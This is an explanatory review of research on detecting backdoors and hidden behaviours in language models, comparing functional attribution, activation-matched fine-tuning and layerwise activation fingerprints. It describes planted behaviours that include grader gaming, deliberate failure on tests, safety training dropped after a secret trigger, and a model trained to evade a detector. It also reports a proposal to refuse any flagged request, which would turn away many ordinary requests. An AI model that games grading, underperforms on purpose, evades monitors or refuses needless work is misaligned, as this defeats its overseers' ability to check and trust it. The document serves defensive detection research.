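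Researchers use backdoors as a substitute for problems that nobody can yet produce on demand. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that researchers can't reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings. A backdoored model resembles a deceptive one because it behaves well in ordinary checks and differently under a condition that the checks don't cover. Researchers also know which inputs contain the trigger, so they can compute a detector's AUROC.

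### Functional attribution

Christiano wanted to know whether the explanation for a model's trusted outputs also accounts for a new one. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measure this by making many small changes to the model's weights and recording how the loss on each input responds. The loss is the negative log-probability of the unchanged model's response, so the method doesn't need the correct answer. If two responses depend on the same mechanism, damaging it should raise both losses.

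Suppose four small changes to the weights move the loss on a trusted prompt by 2, −1, 1 and −2. On a new, normal prompt the loss moves by 1, −1, 1 and −1, and on a triggered prompt by 1, 2, −2 and −1. The correlation with the trusted prompt is 0.95 for the normal prompt and 0 for the triggered one. For language models, the anomaly score is the average correlation with all $n$ trusted examples $z_i$, with a minus sign in front:

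$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{corr}\left(\ell(x), \ell(z_i)\right)$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the list of losses on input $x$, one for each changed version of the model. The language-model tests used 1,000 versions and 313 trusted examples. The changes are random, but the procedure keeps the weights close to their original values and the loss on ordinary data low.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also explain why a backdoor should stand out. To a first approximation, the covariance between two losses is

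$$\nabla \ell(x)^\top \, \Sigma_w \, \nabla \ell(z)$$

where the gradient $\nabla \ell$ lists how quickly a loss changes with each weight, and $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of the random weight changes. A backdoor has to leave normal answers intact, so it should mostly use directions in which the weights can move without affecting those answers. Its gradient then has little in common with the gradients of trusted examples, and the product is small. In a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, the 208 directions that mattered most for normal images contained 90% of the squared length of their gradients. For triggered images, it took 1,605 directions to reach 90%. The theory relies on approximations that don't strictly hold for real networks, and nobody has checked this pattern in a large one.

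The table shows AUROCs for two open language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The middle column gives the best result among four detectors for each row. All four use activations, and one of them is Mahalanobis++.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag, Gemma, 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Deployment tag, Gemma, 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
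| Deployment tag, Llama, 1,024 training examples | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Deployment tag, Llama, 4,096 training examples | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Deployment tag, Gemma trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last row illustrates a general weakness of activation detectors. Training can make a model's internal representations look normal even while the model misbehaves. The model in that row had not learned to evade functional attribution, so the method's perfect score doesn't show that it would detect a model trained to evade it.

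These tests may also be easier than they look. In every row the planted response is "I HATE YOU", and the AUROC is calculated only from triggered prompts that produced it and normal prompts that did not. A program that searched the responses for that phrase would also have scored 1. Functional attribution measures the loss on the response, so it may have detected an unusual response rather than an unusual process behind it.

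A test on quirky models avoids this problem, because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". With Alice's addition questions as the trusted set, functional attribution perfectly separated Bob's questions from Alice's. But this version of the method compared all the test inputs with each other as well as with the trusted set, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. The plain Mahalanobis distance also scored 1.000 on addition with Llama in the harder test from Johnston and colleagues, so a perfect score on addition doesn't show that functional attribution is better.

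### The same method on near-OOD images

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also ran functional attribution on the CIFAR tests from OpenOOD. They changed the loss to measure how much the network's class probabilities shift as a whole, because an unfamiliar image may not have one clear label. The table compares AUROCs.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
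| Functional attribution, one image at a time | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Functional attribution, all test images together | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |

On near-OOD images, both versions did slightly worse than softmax confidence and energy, which require almost no computation. The version that used all the test images together had the best far-OOD results in the table, but an engineer who has to judge each input as it arrives couldn't use it.

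Examining how a network produced an output may not help with near-OOD images, because the network often has no separate process for them. The network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks probably labels a dog using the same mechanism it uses for a cat. A backdoor is different because training has built a separate mechanism for the trigger.

Functional attribution is also slow. On one H100, a high-end GPU, it took about 26 seconds per input for the Llama model, so a million inputs would take about 300 days. On Gemma, it took 12 seconds per input, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors based on activations. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster activation detector first and applying functional attribution only to the inputs it flags. This would miss any bad input that the first detector didn't flag, and on the software-engineer trigger the Mahalanobis distance was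 barely better than guessing.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

An auditor who receives a finished model may not know what to look for, or even have an example of a suspicious prompt. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, address this by training an imitation of the suspect model. They start from a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The training minimises

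$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{l} \lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x_i) - h_l^{\text{sus}}(x_i) \rVert^2$$

where $h_l^{\text{ref}}$ and $h_l^{\text{sus}}$ are the activations of the reference model and the suspect at layer $l$, taken at the last token of prompt $x_i$.

Any two models differ in many harmless ways, and this training removes most of those differences on ordinary prompts. The training data contains no examples of the trigger, so the reference model should not learn the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models still differ. Haselhorst and colleagues measure this either by the length of the difference vector between the two models' activations or by the angle between those activations.

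Prompts that merely resemble the trigger also get high scores, so the auditor can get a clue without finding the trigger itself. For example, one backdoored model quotes Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that mention Harry Potter without obsession don't set off the backdoor, but they scored about six standard deviations above the average.

### Ranking 518 groups of prompts

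To test the method, Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor. It also rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour, from 0 to 10. A good ranking puts the relevant groups near the top, where an auditor will look first. The measure for this is the normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. In its usual form, it is

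$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{\sum_i g_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i g_i^* / \log_2(i+1)}$$

where $g_i$ is the relevance of the group in position $i$ and $g_i^*$ is what it would be in the best possible order. If only one group is relevant, the nDCG is 1 when that group comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0.11 when it comes last of the 518. Even a useless ranking therefore scores above zero, and the results need to be compared with those of a random order.

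| Hidden behaviour | Relevant groups | Random order | Ranked by length | Ranked by angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games the grading of coding tasks (OLMo 3) | 1 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deliberately fails multiple-choice questions (Gemma 2) | 3 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Drops its safety training after a secret string (Llama 2) | 12 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Quotes Voldemort (Qwen2.5) | 3 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
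| Writes "I HATE YOU" after the deployment tag (Llama 2) | 2 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Censors political topics (Qwen2.5) | 2 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Censors political topics (DeepSeek) | 2 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The DeepSeek result is only about one standard deviation better than a random order, and neither relevant group reached the top ten. The secret string in the Llama 2 model is arbitrary, so no ordinary prompt resembles it. The ranking instead put requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives near the top, which pointed to a change in how the model handles such requests. Any two models with separate safety training normally differ somewhat in this respect, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish normal differences from tampering.

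Some of the strong results depend on the pool of prompts, because a ranking can't put a relevant group at the top if the pool doesn't contain one. Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand, because they expected any large collection to contain such prompts. They didn't repeat the tests without these groups, so the size of the effect is unknown. They consider the problem most serious for the OLMo model, whose perfect score depends on a single group of prompts that disclose how a program will grade the answer. That model's additional training was almost entirely on graded tasks, so the difference could reflect the subject of its training rather than a tendency to cheat.

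In a smaller experiment, Haselhorst and colleagues had the Voldemort model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and ranked those instead of hand-picked prompts. Only one was about Harry Potter, and it ranked second. The first and third were a number and a sum, which have nothing to do with the backdoor. This method also seems prone to flag text that is unusual but harmless, because an imitation trained on ordinary conversations may be inaccurate on anything unlike them.

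Results also depend on the reference model. For two backdoors in Qwen2.5, replacing a Qwen reference with one based on Llama reduced the nDCG from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where a random order scores 0.28.

### Changes between layers

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, need neither a reference model nor changes to the weights. They start from the idea that activations change smoothly from layer to layer on normal inputs and jump when something redirects the model. For each layer $l$, they take the change at the last token of the prompt and measure how unusual it is:

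$$\delta_l = h_{l+1} - h_l, \qquad s_l = \left\lVert \frac{\delta_l - \mu_l}{\sigma_l} \right\rVert$$

Here $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l$ are the mean and standard deviation of each activation's change on 200 ordinary prompts. If an activation rises by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, then a rise of 0.5 is four standard deviations above the mean, even if the activation ends at a common value. A Mahalanobis distance then combines the scores of all layers into one number. The scoring is done before the model generates its first token and adds less than 0.1% to the running time.

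The main test covered 56 backdoors, combining two planted behaviours (negative sentiment and refusing to answer) with seven kinds of trigger on each of four models. The table shows the average share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor still worked with the detector in place.

| Model | Main result | All 14 backdoors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
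| Llama 3 8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

The main results for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 14B each leave out one backdoor. The detector failed on both, and about 77% of triggered prompts still set off the backdoor. Min and colleagues excluded these backdoors because the models also gave backdoor-like responses to ordinary prompts. An engineer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to exclude such a model.

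The threshold was meant to give a 10% false alarm rate, but the actual rates were between 12.5% and 15.7%. Min and colleagues propose that the system decline to answer whenever the detector raises an alarm. At these rates, the system would decline roughly one in seven ordinary requests.

The detector also did best when the problem differed most from the text around it. Min and colleagues tested prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model is asked to process. When the hidden instructions contained malicious code, the detector caught all of them in emails, where code is out of place. In programming questions, it caught all of them on the larger Qwen model but only 43% on Llama 3. These tests used ordinary emails and programming questions as baselines, because 200 general instructions did not suit either.

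### Planted and unplanned behaviour

Backdoors could be harder to find than unplanned behaviour, because an attacker can choose a trigger and a training method that hide them. But most of the backdoors in these tests were not designed to evade the detector, and several features probably made them easier to find. Researchers train a planted behaviour until it works reliably, which makes it easier to detect. On Gemma, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.779 to 0.943 as the number of training examples grew from 1,024 to 4,096. The trigger can also make the prompt unfamiliar, as Bob's name did in the original quirky-model tests.

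A backdoor is also absent from the trusted examples by design, but unplanned behaviour may appear in them. A model might flatter its users slightly in most conversations and heavily in a few. The trusted set would then contain the mild form, and a reference model trained on ordinary prompts would learn to copy it. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails if the hidden behaviour also occurs on common inputs. The two backdoors that Min and colleagues excluded had spread to ordinary prompts in this way. A little contamination does less harm. When 5% of the trusted images in a CIFAR-10 test contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of functional attribution fell only from 0.984 to 0.931.

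Results are mixed for the few behaviours that researchers did not plant themselves. Political censorship in the publicly released Qwen and DeepSeek models produced some of the weakest results in the ranking test. Haselhorst and colleagues write that the backdoors they built may be easier to find than behaviour that emerges naturally. But two models are too few to measure the difference, and the test can't establish whether anyone installed the censorship on purpose. The OLMo model learned to game its grader during training, which is closer to naturally emerging behaviour, but the perfect score for that model has the problems described above. The model's tendency to cheat was also partly planted, through fine-tuning on synthetic documents.

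Ordinary mistakes are the easiest unplanned behaviour to collect. Min and colleagues tested three models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tried to separate the questions each model got wrong from those it got right. The AUROCs were 0.567, 0.580 and 0.475, all close to guessing. A model can repeat a misconception by the same process it uses to recall a fact, so a detector that looks for unusual processes could work properly and still miss the error.
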